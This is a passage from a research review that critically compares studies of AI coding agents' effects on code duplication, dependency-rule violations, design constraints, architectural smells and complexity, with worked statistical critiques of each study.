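Large projects dominate medians over all pairs, so the statistical tests gave each project equal weight. In Java, similarity was significantly lower in both 2024 and 2026 than in 2021, whether measured by CodeT5 or CodeBLEU*. In Python, no change was significant.

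The fall in Java similarity may come from the study's design. The 2021 figures cover every function in the projects at that point, about a million. The later figures cover only functions added since the previous snapshot, about 100,000 in 2024 and 90,000 in 2026. A function is more likely to have a close match when there are ten times as many functions to compare it with, so similarity would tend to fall after 2021 even if nobody changed how they wrote code. Marchezan and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

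Comparing 2024 with 2026 is fairer because the two groups are similar in size. Every similarity score in the table rises between those years, but when each project is weighted equally, the change in Java was close to zero. In Python, CodeBLEU* similarity rose in most projects. The effect was large by the study's own scale but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). This comparison therefore provides no evidence that similarity fell after agents arrived, and weak evidence that it rose in Python.

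Neither comparison covers the fault in the web shop. The later groups contain only new functions, so the method appears to match new functions with each other and not with those already in the project. It can detect an agent writing the same helper twice, but not an agent rewriting a helper from 2019. Marchezan and colleagues give an example it can detect from an Azure sample project, where two nearly identical functions from the agent era look up a workspace's identifier, one in the main code and one in the test folder. People also write such duplicates, such as two almost identical deletion functions from 2021 in doccano, a tool for labeling text.

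The duplicated-lines figures include copies of old code, but agents would have to duplicate a lot of code to change them much. The projects had about 20,000 functions each in 2021 and gained roughly 2,000 by 2024 and another 1,800 by 2026, so about one function in 13 was added after 2024. If 6% of the older code and 12% of the newest code were duplicated, the overall rate would be only about 6.5%. People also wrote some of the newest code, which further dilutes any effect of agents.

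The clearest improvement was in code smells, patterns that SonarQube flags as likely to make code harder to maintain. There were 7.34% fewer code smells per function in 2026 than in 2021, and the estimated effort per function to fix them was 10.98% lower. Adding many short, clean functions lowers both figures, even if those functions duplicate existing ones. The study also had no comparison group of projects without agents, and Marchezan and colleagues say refactoring or changes in development practice could explain the improvement.

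### A vendor's test of reuse

DesignVerse, a startup in Bucharest, directly tested whether agents use a company's existing code. *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) describes the startup's report, which covers 15 private codebases in sectors such as banking, aviation and defense. Each codebase is 15 to 20 years old and has more than a million lines, and most are in Ada, C++ or COBOL.

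Two widely used agents, which DesignVerse does not name, used the companies' internal components in 55% to 59% of tasks, while DesignVerse's own system did so in 92%. A task counted as failed if the agent invented an interface or library, or chose a public one when an internal one existed.

This is a vendor's claim about a problem that its product is meant to solve. Outsiders can't repeat the test, because the code is private and the agents are anonymous. DesignVerse's system also ran on a different model from the agents, so the 92% does not show how much the added company context helped. Constantin's account mentions no human developers doing the same tasks, and an engineer new to a 20-year-old COBOL system might also miss many of its components. The failures also combine different mistakes, such as rewriting an existing interface and calling one that doesn't exist, and tests would usually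 catch the latter.

According to DesignVerse, both agents had full access to the repositories, but no custom rules or extra documents. This matters for the hypothesis that agents make up for their lack of memory by searching. If the figures are roughly right, being able to search a codebase does not ensure that an agent finds the code it should reuse, at least in old systems written in less common languages.

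### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares with what.

| Study | Whose new code | Where it looks for duplicates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Agents and people, separately | Existing functions in the same repository | Agents' changes score higher |
| GitClear | Everyone | Repeated blocks of lines | Duplication is rising |
| Mao and colleagues | Mostly ChatGPT, and people before AI | Files in the same group | Human files have more |
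| Marchezan and colleagues | Everyone, in projects with agents | New functions in the same project | No consistent change |
| DesignVerse's report, per Constantin | Two agents | The company's own components | Agents reuse them in 55% to 59% of tasks |

The web shop's agent wrote `show_amount` although `format_price` already existed. This would raise the Max Redundancy Score. GitClear would not count it because the function has only three lines. Mao and colleagues would not count it because a person wrote the original, and Marchezan and colleagues' similarity scores would not reflect it because the original is older. An agent could therefore repeatedly rewrite existing helpers without changing most of these figures.

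The type of clone could explain why Huang et al. and Mao et al. got opposite results. If people mostly copy and paste while AI tools mostly rewrite the same logic from scratch, a tool that matches text will find more duplication in human code, and an embedding model may find more in AI-written code. Both results could then be correct. No one has tested this by counting each type of clone in comparable code written by agents and people.

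None of the comparisons with people isolates the work of current agents. The agents in AIDev date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and much of the code that Mao and colleagues studied came from chatbots. Marchezan and colleagues have code from 2026, but they can't tell which functions agents wrote.

Huang and colleagues' study is stronger evidence than the larger studies on whether agents rewrite functions that a repository already contains, because it is the only one that compares agents with people on this. Its result suggests that agents do so more often. The drop in calls to other functions that GitClear reported is consistent with this, but neither source gives a reliable size for the difference.

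A controlled experiment could compare how often agents and people duplicate existing functionality. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* (2026) uses a suitable design for a related question, in which the same follow-up task builds on either an agent's code or a person's. To study reuse, researchers could have an agent and a person make the same change to the same repository, then count how many of each one's new functions already had an equivalent there. This would remove differences in task and project, and show whether one needed more new functions than the other.

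## Whether agents break stated design rules

Coding agents rarely break a team's written dependency rules in ordinary commits. The only study to compare agents with people on this found too few violations to tell whether agents break these rules more often. On benchmarks, agents' changes often violate a project's design conventions, but most of those conventions are unwritten or take judgment to apply.

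### Rules in context files

Ghimire and Damian took their rules from context files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which agents load at the start of each session. The median file in their sample had 142 lines. The web shop's file could state that code in `ui` must never import `storage`.

They turned sentences like this one into checks in three steps. A search for words such as "never", "only" and "import" found 1,645 candidate sentences in 875 projects. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then picked out the dependency rules and rewrote each one as a list of the folders it covers and the imports it forbids. Finally, Ghimire compared every rewritten rule with the original sentence and the repository. About half of the 357 sentences that stated a rule could not be checked, for instance because they named a part of the system that matched no folder. The others produced 184 rules in 115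 projects. Of these, 126 restrict imports between parts of a project and 58 restrict the use of an outside library.

An ordinary program, not a language model, checked the imports against the rules. It reported that the code already broke 51 rules on the day they were written. Ghimire confirmed 33 of these, or 18% of all the rules. In most of the other 18 cases, the check did not match what the rule's author meant, often because it ignored an exception. The true number is probably higher than 33, because Ghimire also reviewed 40 of the 129 rules that had seemed intact throughout and found that the program had missed violations of five. At that rate, the code broke about 16 of the 129.

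In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the forbidden imports were older than the project's first context file. Some of these rules describe a migration that the team has not finished. One bars agents from using the interface library MUI because the team is removing it. The code contained 132 imports of MUI when the rule appeared and 74 at the end of the study. Another project bans a Go library from its business code, which imported it 107 times at both points.

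The agent instructions in the second project contain a prohibition that the existing code violates 107 times. Ghimire and Damian suggest an experiment to test whether agents follow the instructions or the code when the two conflict. Old violations also make it harder to compare agents with people, because a total count would mostly reflect code written before the rule.

### Fourteen breaks in 7,480 commits

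To avoid this problem, Ghimire and Damian looked only at commits made after each rule appeared. They checked every commit that changed a file the rule covered, and counted a violation if the commit added a forbidden import rather than moving an existing one. The program flagged 30 commits, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them.

| | Commits | Confirmed breaks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent-assisted** | 1,728 | 5 | 0.29% |
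| **Other** | 5,752 | 9 | 0.16% |

One of the five agent-assisted breaks imported a graphical toolkit into a layer that was not supposed to use one. Another imported a library directly, although the project wanted developers to use it through the project's own wrapper. This second break closely resembles the web shop's discount page, which bypasses `service`.

Agent-assisted commits break rules at about 1.8 times the rate of other commits, but projects differ in how much they use agents and how often anyone breaks their rules. Ghimire and Damian therefore compared the two groups within each project and combined the results into an odds ratio, which is 1 if there is no difference. Their estimate was 2.6, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 10.2, so the data are compatible with agents breaking rules somewhat less often than people, equally often, or about ten times as often.

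The interval is so wide because there were only 14 breaks. Agents assisted with 23% of the commits, so if the rates were equal, about three of the 14 breaks would have been in agent-assisted commits, but five were. If the breaks were independent, five or more would occur by chance about one time in five, which is too often to count as evidence of a difference. But the result doesn't show that the groups are equal, because a sample this small would probably miss a real 1.8-fold difference. Ghimire and Damian estimate that an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 54,000 commits, or roughly 100 confirmed breaks. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the similarity of commits from the same project.

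Even with a larger sample, the ratio could be biased in either direction. The comparison is per commit, and agent-assisted commits tend to be much larger, so size alone could produce a ratio of 1.8. Hidden agent use in the "other" group would lower the ratio, and three of 53 sampled commits in that group had a trace of an agent.

The absolute rates are also uncertain. Ghimire and Damian checked 100 commits that the program had not flagged and found no missed rule breaks, but that result is compatible with a true rate of missed breaks as high as 3%, more than ten times the confirmed rate.

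Agents may also repair rule violations less often than humans do. Only two of the 29 commits that removed forbidden imports were agent-assisted, whereas equal rates would have produced about seven. This gap is less likely to be due to chance than the difference in how often agents and humans break the rules, but one team removing one library could account for several of the human repairs.

### Structural requirements and working code

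Controlled tests avoid the shortage of data by giving agents tasks with many requirements. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked agents to build the server for a website where users publish articles and comment on them. Every task used the same specification, but the structural requirements varied. An agent might have to divide the code into four layers, use a particular database, or access that database through an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that translates between a program's objects and database tables. Ten combinations of these requirements in eight web frameworks gave 80 tasks.

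Each run's score is the share of 291 checks on the running server that pass, but a run scores zero if a separate inspection of the code finds that it broke a structural requirement. The three strongest models worked on a subset of 16 tasks, which added the requirements one at a time. MiniMax-M2.5 ran in two agent programs, OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent, and the other two models ran only in Mini-SWE-Agent.

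| Model and agent program | No requirement | Layers | Layers and PostgreSQL | Layers, PostgreSQL and ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands** | 96% | 97% | 87% | 79% |
| **MiniMax-M2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent** | 89% | 93% | 67% | 58% |
| **Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent** | 85% | 71% | 63% | 54% |
| **GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent** | 78% | 49% | 27% | 48% |

Each figure covers only four tasks, which may explain why GPT-5.2 did better with three requirements than with two. The average score for the more capable combinations of model and agent program fell by 30 percentage points from no requirements to all three. Across all 11 combinations, the average fall was 27 points, the figure Ghimire and Damian cite.

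The agents mostly followed the rules, even when they had more of them. Without the penalty for broken requirements, the average fall was 28 points instead of 30. At most 0.7% of the runs that passed the tests violated a structural requirement. The programs had the prescribed structure but worked less well. Among the failed runs of one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, 71% had logic errors, such as a database query that returned the wrong rows, and only 1% failed because of a broken requirement.

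Violations were more common in programs that only partly worked. With all three requirements, the penalty lowered Qwen3-Coder-Next's score in OpenHands from 30.0% to 27.6%, so about 8% of the checks it passed came from programs that broke a requirement.

Much of the fall in scores probably reflects extra work. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single requirement. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points, SQLite by 14, layers by nine, and an ORM by less than two. A server with no database requirement can keep its data in memory, which is simpler to get right. The nine points for layers are the best estimate of how much having to respect boundaries reduces an agent's score, and in the table, MiniMax-M2.5's score did not fall when layers were the only requirement.

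The inspection also missed imports that skipped a layer. The instructions allowed each layer to depend only on the layer directly below it, but the inspection caught only imports that pointed upward. Code that handles web requests could import the data layer directly, bypassing the business logic as in the web shop, and still pass. Agents may therefore have broken the layer rule more often than the figures indicate.

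Dente and colleagues also created 20 tasks in existing programs that had layers and a database. They removed a feature, such as comments, and asked an agent to write it again. GPT-5.2 passed every test in 50% or 55% of these tasks, depending on the agent program, and the other models did worse. Agents therefore also have trouble when they must infer the structure from existing code. But the study didn't include a version of these tasks without the structure, so the result doesn't show how much of the trouble the structure caused.

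### Conventions from code review

Dependency rules are only a small part of what reviewers care about. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 495 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) in six open-source projects. It links these issues to 1,787 design constraints, such as which errors a function should catch or which existing code it should reuse. Each constraint describes a design problem, the solutions the project prefers and when they apply.

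Language models extracted the constraints from past code review discussions. Two people then checked all 2,458 proposed links between a constraint and an issue, and a third settled disagreements. They discarded more than a quarter of the links.

One issue concerned duplicate results from database queries in Django, a Python web framework. An agent running on Gemini 3 Pro fixed it by calling `distinct()`, and the fix passed every test. Django's developers had once accepted the same fix but reverted it because it did not handle duplicates correctly with PostgreSQL. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years before they agreed on another solution.

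Three language models voted on whether each patch (a proposed code change) satisfied a constraint, violated it, or wasn't covered by it. In a sample of patches, human experts agreed with the vote 81% of the time. The issues came from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. These are the results for five of the seven combinations of model and agent program.

| Model and agent program | Benchmark | Passed the tests | Satisfied every applicable constraint | Violated at least one | No constraint applied |
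|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kimi-K2, SWE-agent** | Pro | 18% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-agent** | Pro | 43% | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| **Kimi-K2, Lingxi** | Verified | 70% | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonar** | Verified | 74% | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro, Live-SWE-agent** | Verified | 77% | 43% | 36% | 21% |

Whether code passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it followed the design rules. Yu and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and found no value above 0.12. The true association may be stronger, since random errors by the judges would weaken the measured one.

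In six of the seven combinations, fewer than half of the patches that passed the tests satisfied every applicable constraint. The rest include patches to which no constraint applied, so not all of them violated one. Based on the published shares, between 28% and 47% of Gemini 3 Pro's passing patches violated at least one constraint. Even 28% is a large share, since an ordinary benchmark would count these patches as successes.

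These results do not show that agents violate constraints more often than people. Yu and colleagues give no violation rate for human patches, and they note that some patches approved by developers also failed to meet the constraints. Their method of finding constraints also favors points that people tend to miss, because many constraints began as a reviewer's objection to a human developer's first draft, which the developer then corrected. The agents' patches had no such review, so comparing them with those first drafts would be fairer.

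*SWE-Gate* (2026) replaces the language-model judges with tests. Each repair task has one test for the repair and another for a constraint that a reviewer might impose. Each task also has a reference solution that passes only the repair test, showing that a correct repair can still break the constraint, and another that passes both tests, showing that an agent could have satisfied both. This is more reliable than asking a model, but it only works for constraints that a test can check.

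### Whether written guidance helps

Agents often break design rules even after being told them. Yu and colleagues gave agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37% to 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 40% to 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model got below 30%. One agent recognized that it should reuse Django's existing code for minimum and maximum values, but its revised patch still reimplemented the logic in some cases. Every model except GPT-5 also passed fewer tests after the revisions.

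*Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents* (Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, 2026) reports more encouraging results from three experiments in which an agent wrote code with human oversight. Conformance improved substantially when the agent had an architecture document. When it also had an explicit implementation plan, the code became more modular and worked better. The study used one agent and tested one main use of the program, so it shows that a document can help but not how much it would help in a typical project.

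The format of an architecture description may also affect how well agents conform to it. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) tests this and, according to Ghimire and Damian's summary, finds that structured descriptions help weaker models most.

Most studies of context files measure whether the agent completes its task, not whether it respects the architecture. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written context files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files generated by a language model lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant. Generated files increased the cost by more than 20%, partly because agents explored and tested more.

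*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents given the full context file, a hint about where to look things up, or neither. Ghimire and Damian report that it found little or no gain in success, at a higher cost. They cite an opposite result on cost from Lulla and colleagues, who found that agents finished faster and produced less text when they had an `AGENTS.md` file.

Architectural rules may be useful even if they don't raise the success rate. The web shop's page passes its tests whether or not it goes through `service`, so an agent would not score higher for following the layer rule. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally followed explicit instructions, while overviews of the repository did not help. They recommend limiting context files to specific requirements that the project's other documentation leaves out. Ghimire and Damian cite Zhang and colleagues,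 who found that prohibitions were the most helpful kind of rule, and McMillan, who found that agents follow instructions less well as a session goes on. A dependency rule is a prohibition, so it should work fairly well, at least early in a session.

### Why commits and benchmarks give different pictures

Agents broke a rule in 0.29% of real commits, whereas around 40% of their patches on Yu and colleagues' benchmark violated a constraint. The kind of rule probably explains much of this gap. The rules in the commit study were explicit, and a program could check them by reading imports. Agents also obeyed nearly all such rules in Dente and colleagues' experiment. The benchmark's constraints came from code review. They were unwritten at first, and many required the agent to weigh one design against another. Telling agents about these constraints reduced violations only slightly, so the need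 for judgment seems to matter more than whether the rule is written down.

One earlier result doesn't fit this explanation neatly. In Sharma's ContextCov experiment, agents that had only the instruction file broke a checked rule in a third of their changes. However, the checks were strict and also covered coding style, and each change could break any of many rules.

The studies also differ in how often an agent has a reason to break a rule. Most commits that touch the web shop's `ui` folder change a label or a layout and don't need the database. If only one commit in 50 needed data from `storage`, a break rate of 0.29% per commit would mean that agents broke the rule in about 14% of the commits where they had a reason to. On the benchmark, human annotators judged at least one constraint relevant to every issue, with an average of 3.6 per issue.

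Reviewers and automatic checks also remove some violations before they reach a project's history, whereas the benchmarks evaluate the agent's patch without this filtering. Filtering can also hide a difference between agents and people, because if reviewers catch most violations by both, few remain to compare.

Task difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the violations. Reference solutions for the SWE-bench Pro issues change 198 lines on average, compared with 13 in SWE-bench Verified, and agents pass far fewer of the Pro tests. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 violated a constraint in 37% of its patches on both benchmarks, and Kimi-K2 did so in 43% on both. The comparison is rough because the agent programs and projects differed, but it agrees with the server-building experiment, where additional requirements made programs fail more tests but mostly didn't change whether they followed the prescribed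 structure.

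## Whether agents add architectural smells

Established projects that adopt coding agents don't appear to gain architectural smells faster than similar projects that don't, at least in the first six months. Only one study has tested this against a comparison group. Several other studies found more warnings and more complex code after projects adopted AI tools, and nobody has shown why the results differ.

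### Finding suspect structure without a stated design

Few open-source projects state their intended architecture in a form that a program can check, but a tool can find architectural smells from the dependency graph alone. Larsen and Moghaddam used Arcan, which detects four kinds of smell in Java programs. It analyzes classes, Java's basic units of code, and packages, which are groups of classes. The following examples use the web shop with a few packages added.

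A cyclic dependency is a chain of dependencies that leads back to its starting point.

```
service → storage → service
```

The shop would have this smell if `storage` imported anything from `service`. A programmer could then no longer test or reuse either package without the other.

An unstable dependency is a dependency on a package that is less stable than the one that uses it. The instability of a package is

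I = Ce / (Ca + Ce)

Ce is the number of packages that a given package depends on, and Ca is the number that depend on it. If many packages depend on it and it depends on few, its instability is near 0.

```
ui    ─┐                         ┌→ mail
admin ─┼→ service → promotions ──┼→ calendar
api   ─┘                         └→ tax
```

In this graph, `service` has an instability of 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25 and `promotions` has 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75. A change to `mail`, `calendar` or `tax` may force a change to `promotions`, which can then affect `service` and the three packages that rely on `service`.

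A hub-like dependency is a component with many dependencies in both directions. Real hubs have far more than the six shown here.

```
ui    ─┐           ┌→ storage
admin ─┼→ service ─┼→ mail
api   ─┘           └→ tax
```

A god component is a package that has grown too large and does too many jobs.

```
ui (3,000 lines) → service (60,000 lines) → storage (4,000 lines)
```

A smell is only a proxy for erosion. The agent's discount page breaks the shop's layer rule, but Arcan would report nothing, because the import from `ui` to `storage` creates no cycle and leads to a more stable package. Conversely, if a team has decided to let two packages import each other, the cycle is a smell but not a violation. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge this limit. They chose smells because earlier researchers treated them as signs of erosion and linked them to code that is harder to maintain. Arcan also makes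 mistakes, with published estimates of its precision on Java projects ranging from 70% to 100%.

### Smell counts after projects adopt an agent

Larsen and Moghaddam matched each of 90 Java projects that had a visible trace of an agent with a similar project that had none. They ran Arcan on monthly snapshots of the code, from six months before adoption to six months after. The final data cover 1,811 snapshots from 74 adopters and 77 controls. Of the adopters, 44 used Claude Code, and nearly all the others used Cursor or Copilot.

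These are the difference-in-differences estimates of the effect of adoption.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of smells** | +1.1% | −8.1% to +11.2% | 0.82 |
| **Lines of code** | +12.8% | +4.2% to +22.0% | 0.003 |
| **Smells per 1,000 lines** | −6.7% | −11.0% to −2.3% | 0.004 |

Larsen and Moghaddam found that smell density fell after adoption, by 5.5% at one month and about 9.5% at six months. They had expected it to rise because earlier studies had found that AI tools made code more complex.

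Cyclic dependencies make up most of the total smell count. An average snapshot had 333 of them and fewer than ten of each other smell, so even doubling the number of hubs would barely change the total. When each smell is tested separately, the only hint of harm is a 5.8% rise in unstable dependencies. This rise would be significant on its own (p = 0.032) but is not after correcting for testing four smells (p = 0.128). The numbers of cycles, hubs and god components did not change significantly. The god component result is weak evidence, because more than three quarters of the snapshots had none.

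### How density falls while nothing improves

Suppose a program has 100 smells in 50,000 lines, or 2 per 1,000 lines. If it changes by the estimated amounts, it will have 101.1 smells in 56,400 lines, or 1.793 per 1,000. Density falls by 10.4%, even though all the old smells remain and the total rises slightly. Larsen and Moghaddam point out that a headline saying agents improve architecture would be wrong.

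The published fall is 6.7% instead of 10.4%, mainly because the statistical model adds 1 to the density before taking its logarithm. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined for snapshots with no smells, but it also shrinks the percentage change. In the example, the model would compare 2.793 with 3, a fall of 6.9%. When Larsen and Moghaddam left out the snapshots without smells and used the plain logarithm, they got a fall of 13.0%.

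The extra code seems to have fewer smells per line than the old code. In the example, there are only 1.1 new smells in 6,400 new lines, or 0.17 per 1,000 lines. This isn't necessarily a sign of good design, because a smell usually requires a particular pattern of dependencies. An agent could add thousands of lines to existing classes, or write a new package that hardly anything uses, without creating a smell.

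### Limits of the null result

The data don't rule out that agents add smells. The interval for the number of smells includes increases of up to 11.2%, so smells may have grown almost as fast as the code. Smells may also take longer than six months to appear. Larsen and Moghaddam cite research on systems written by people, where smells persist and compound over time, and recommend checking again after a year or more.

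All the projects were established Java programs with at least six months of history before they adopted agents. An agent that adds a feature to such a project can follow the existing package structure, while an agent that starts a new project has to choose the structure itself.

The study also lost 29 of the 180 matched projects (16 adopters and 13 controls), mostly because Arcan failed on every snapshot, often by running out of memory on the largest projects. If agents do the most damage in very large systems, the study would have missed it. The change in density ranges from −9.9% to −2.3% under different assumptions about the lost projects, and −2.3% is not distinguishable from zero.

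Many of the smells are also small for a study of architecture. More than half of the cycles were between classes, which may be in the same package. The density of smells between packages fell by 3.0%, which was not quite significant (p = 0.074). In about a fifth of the month-to-month comparisons, nobody had changed the code. When Larsen and Moghaddam removed projects with three or more months without changes, 94 projects remained and the fall in smell density was no longer significant.

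### More warnings and complexity in the code itself

He and colleagues found large increases in static analysis warnings and cognitive complexity, both measured with SonarQube, among their 806 projects that adopted Cursor. Cognitive complexity is a score that rises with branches, loops and nesting, and is meant to reflect how hard code is to understand. Both measures stayed high after an initial burst of extra code faded. The increases were larger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's configuration files also made most of the commits, which supports the view that Cursor caused them.

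*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied almost the same method to agents that open pull requests. It separated projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent from projects that already used an AI code editor. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) then divided these adopters by whether the repository contained configuration for AI tools, such as a file of coding rules.

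The table gives the estimated effects. Those marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Study and group | Warnings | Complexity | Duplicated lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Cursor | +30.3% | +41.6% | +7.0% (n.s.) |
| Agarwal and colleagues, agent first | +17.7% | +34.9% | +7.9% (n.s.) |
| Agarwal and colleagues, AI editor first | +19.0% (n.s.) | +42.9% | −0.9% (n.s.) |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, agent first, no configuration | +24.1% | +52.7% | +15.4% |
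| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, agent first, with configuration | +14.0% | +26.7% | +14.2% |

Complexity rose in every group, but the size of the increase is uncertain. He et al. fitted a second model that also accounted for each project's values in the previous month. They linked most of the growth in warnings and complexity to growth in the codebase, found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings, and estimated that Cursor raised complexity by about 9%. The 9% figure measures the increase beyond what the previous month's complexity would predict, so it is not directly comparable with the 41.6% figure.

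He et al. also estimated the main effects in two other ways. One gave smaller but still significant increases. The other, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters, found no significant change in either measure. They suggest that these monthly groups were too small to reveal a real effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because this method's 95% interval for complexity ends at about +20%, well below the main estimate of 41.6%. The methods also adjust for different things, since the main one accounts for changes in project size and activity after adoption, while this one uses only conditions before adoption.

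Warnings rose 30%, and the number of lines added per month rose 28.6%. These figures don't support Larsen and Moghaddam's conclusion that each line got slightly worse, because that would require comparing the rise in warnings with the growth of the whole codebase.

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, projects that already used an AI editor did not produce significantly more code after adopting an agent, yet their complexity rose by 43%. This suggests that code volume alone does not explain the increase. However, complexity was already elevated two months before the first agent pull request, so something else may have started the rise. The group is also small, with 117 adopters and 73 controls.

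The benefit of configuration files is uncertain too. Complexity rose about twice as much in projects without them, but if the two estimates are independent, the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues add that teams with such files may be more disciplined or use better models. The researchers checked for the files at the end of the study, so some teams may have added them only after adopting an agent.

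The results for duplication are the least clear. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found a significant increase of about 15% both in projects with configuration and in those without, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had found only 8% for nearly the same projects combined. An average can't be lower than the figures for both groups, so the data or the calculation must have changed between the two studies. SonarQube also usually ignores duplicates shorter than ten statements or 100 tokens, so it usually doesn't count short duplicated helpers.

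### Systems that agents build from scratch

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, studied agents that design a whole system, a case the Java study left out. They ran Qwen-Coder 480B in MetaGPT, a framework in which several agents take roles such as architect and engineer. The agents built five Python applications, including a Pac-Man game and the back end of an online bookstore. Each application had four versions, and each version's prompt specified more features than the last.

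Zhu and colleagues then looked for smells with PyExamine, a detector for Python. The most common ones they found included unstable dependencies and scattered functionality, where related behavior is spread over several parts of a program. They call this combination a "modular mirage" because the agents divided the code into files without keeping related behavior together.

Their main claim, which they call the "Volume-Quality Inverse Law", is that the volume of code almost perfectly predicts architectural decay. Across 20 programs, the rank correlation between lines of code and number of architectural smells was 0.94, where 1 would mean that sorting the programs by size also sorts them by number of smells.

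The correlation doesn't support such a law, because larger programs tend to have more of almost everything. These invented programs have a rank correlation of exactly 1.

| Lines of code | Architectural smells | Smells per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 12 | 3 |

The number of smells rises with every step in size, but density falls by half. If quality were really declining, smells would grow faster than the code, and a rank correlation between size and raw counts can't show whether they do. Zhu and colleagues could also have reported density, because they recorded the size of each program. The Java study shows that density can mislead too, so a comparison needs both the number of smells and the amount of code.

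Zhu and colleagues also didn't compare models with people on whole systems, only on 90 short programming-contest problems, where Qwen-Coder 480B wrote 11 overly long functions and people wrote one. Ghimire and Damian cite the study as evidence that more capable models write more bloated and more coupled code. The contest results give some support to the claim about bloat, but only one model built whole systems, so the study can't show how coupling between modules changes with capability.

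Zhu and colleagues also conclude that more detailed prompts don't prevent decay, since the number of smells did not differ significantly between the four versions. But the later prompts mainly added features, such as coins to collect in a game, and gave no further guidance on structure. Instructions about structure do seem to matter. In preliminary trials, the agents often put everything into one script or one huge class, so Zhu and colleagues told them in every prompt to write modular code.

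### Agents' refactoring is mostly local

Refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, is the usual way to remove a smell. If agents refactored the connections between packages well, they could offset some of the damage they or others cause.

*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li et al., 2025) examined 14,998 commits by agents in Java projects, 89% of them by Codex. About a quarter of the commits were explicitly meant to refactor code. The most common operations were renaming a variable and changing a variable's type, which usually don't affect the dependencies between packages.

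People's refactoring is similar by this measure. Edits confined to the inside of a function made up 27.6% of agents' refactoring operations and 24.4% of people's. "High-level" operations made up 52.4% and 54.9%, respectively. This category includes any change to how other code refers to a function or class, even a new name, so a high-level refactoring may leave the architecture unchanged.

The reported reasons for refactoring differ more. Removing duplication was the purpose of 1.1% of agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% for people, and reuse was the purpose of 4.6%, compared with 12.9%. This fits the evidence that agents largely overlook existing functions, but the figures are hard to compare. A language model inferred the agents' purposes from commits, while the human figures come from an earlier survey of Microsoft developers.

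Horikawa and colleagues also counted smells before and after each refactoring commit, using a tool that detects design problems such as cyclic dependencies. The median change was zero, though a few of the agents' commits removed many smells.

Better instructions may change what agents refactor. In *From Cosmetic to Structural (2026)*, 57% of an agent's operations in Java and 70% in Python were low-level changes when it had no explicit guidance. With guidance based on code metrics, these shares fell to 32% and 49%, and the agent removed most of the overly long methods. But when a long method is split up, the pieces have to pass data to each other, so an agent told to reduce complexity could add coupling.

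### Why code and architecture might change differently

Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents write more complex code inside modules but respect the boundaries between them. They call this explanation untested, but it fits the finding that agents rarely break written dependency rules in ordinary commits. A direct test would list every new dependency between packages and check whether an agent or a person added it.

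Agents may also avoid dependencies by duplicating code. If an agent reimplements a tax calculation in `ui` instead of importing it, the code gets longer and more complex, but the smell count would stay flat because the dependency graph has no new arrow. This is untested too, although Huang and colleagues' results suggest that agents reimplement existing functions more often than people do.

Code growth could explain part of the difference. Every new function can add warnings and complexity, whereas a new smell usually requires new dependencies. He and colleagues partly tested this with their second model and found that codebase size was closely tied to both warnings and complexity. Size did not explain all of the rise in complexity, and nobody has run a similar analysis with smells.

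Smells may also take longer to build up. An agent can write an overly complex function in one change, but a package becomes a hub only after many separate changes have connected other packages to it. No study has followed smells long enough after adoption to test this.

The studies also covered different projects and agents. He and colleagues studied Cursor adopters, mostly in TypeScript and Python projects with few in Java, while most adopters in Larsen and Moghaddam's Java study used Claude Code. The choice of agent may matter, since Kraishan found that Claude Code's changes were more deeply nested than those of other agents and people, though they were also much larger. Kraishan warns against treating all agents' code as one population. Configuration files are less likely to explain the different results. They helped identify adopters in the Java study, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues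 link them to smaller increases in complexity, but He and colleagues also used such files to identify adopters and still found a large increase.

If the method that found no significant rise in complexity is right, there may be little difference to explain. Measuring complexity and architectural smells in the same projects would help settle this. Larsen and Moghaddam have published their monthly data and the scripts that produced them, so other researchers could run SonarQube on the same snapshots and check whether complexity rose where the number of smells did not.

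## What happens when agents build on their own code

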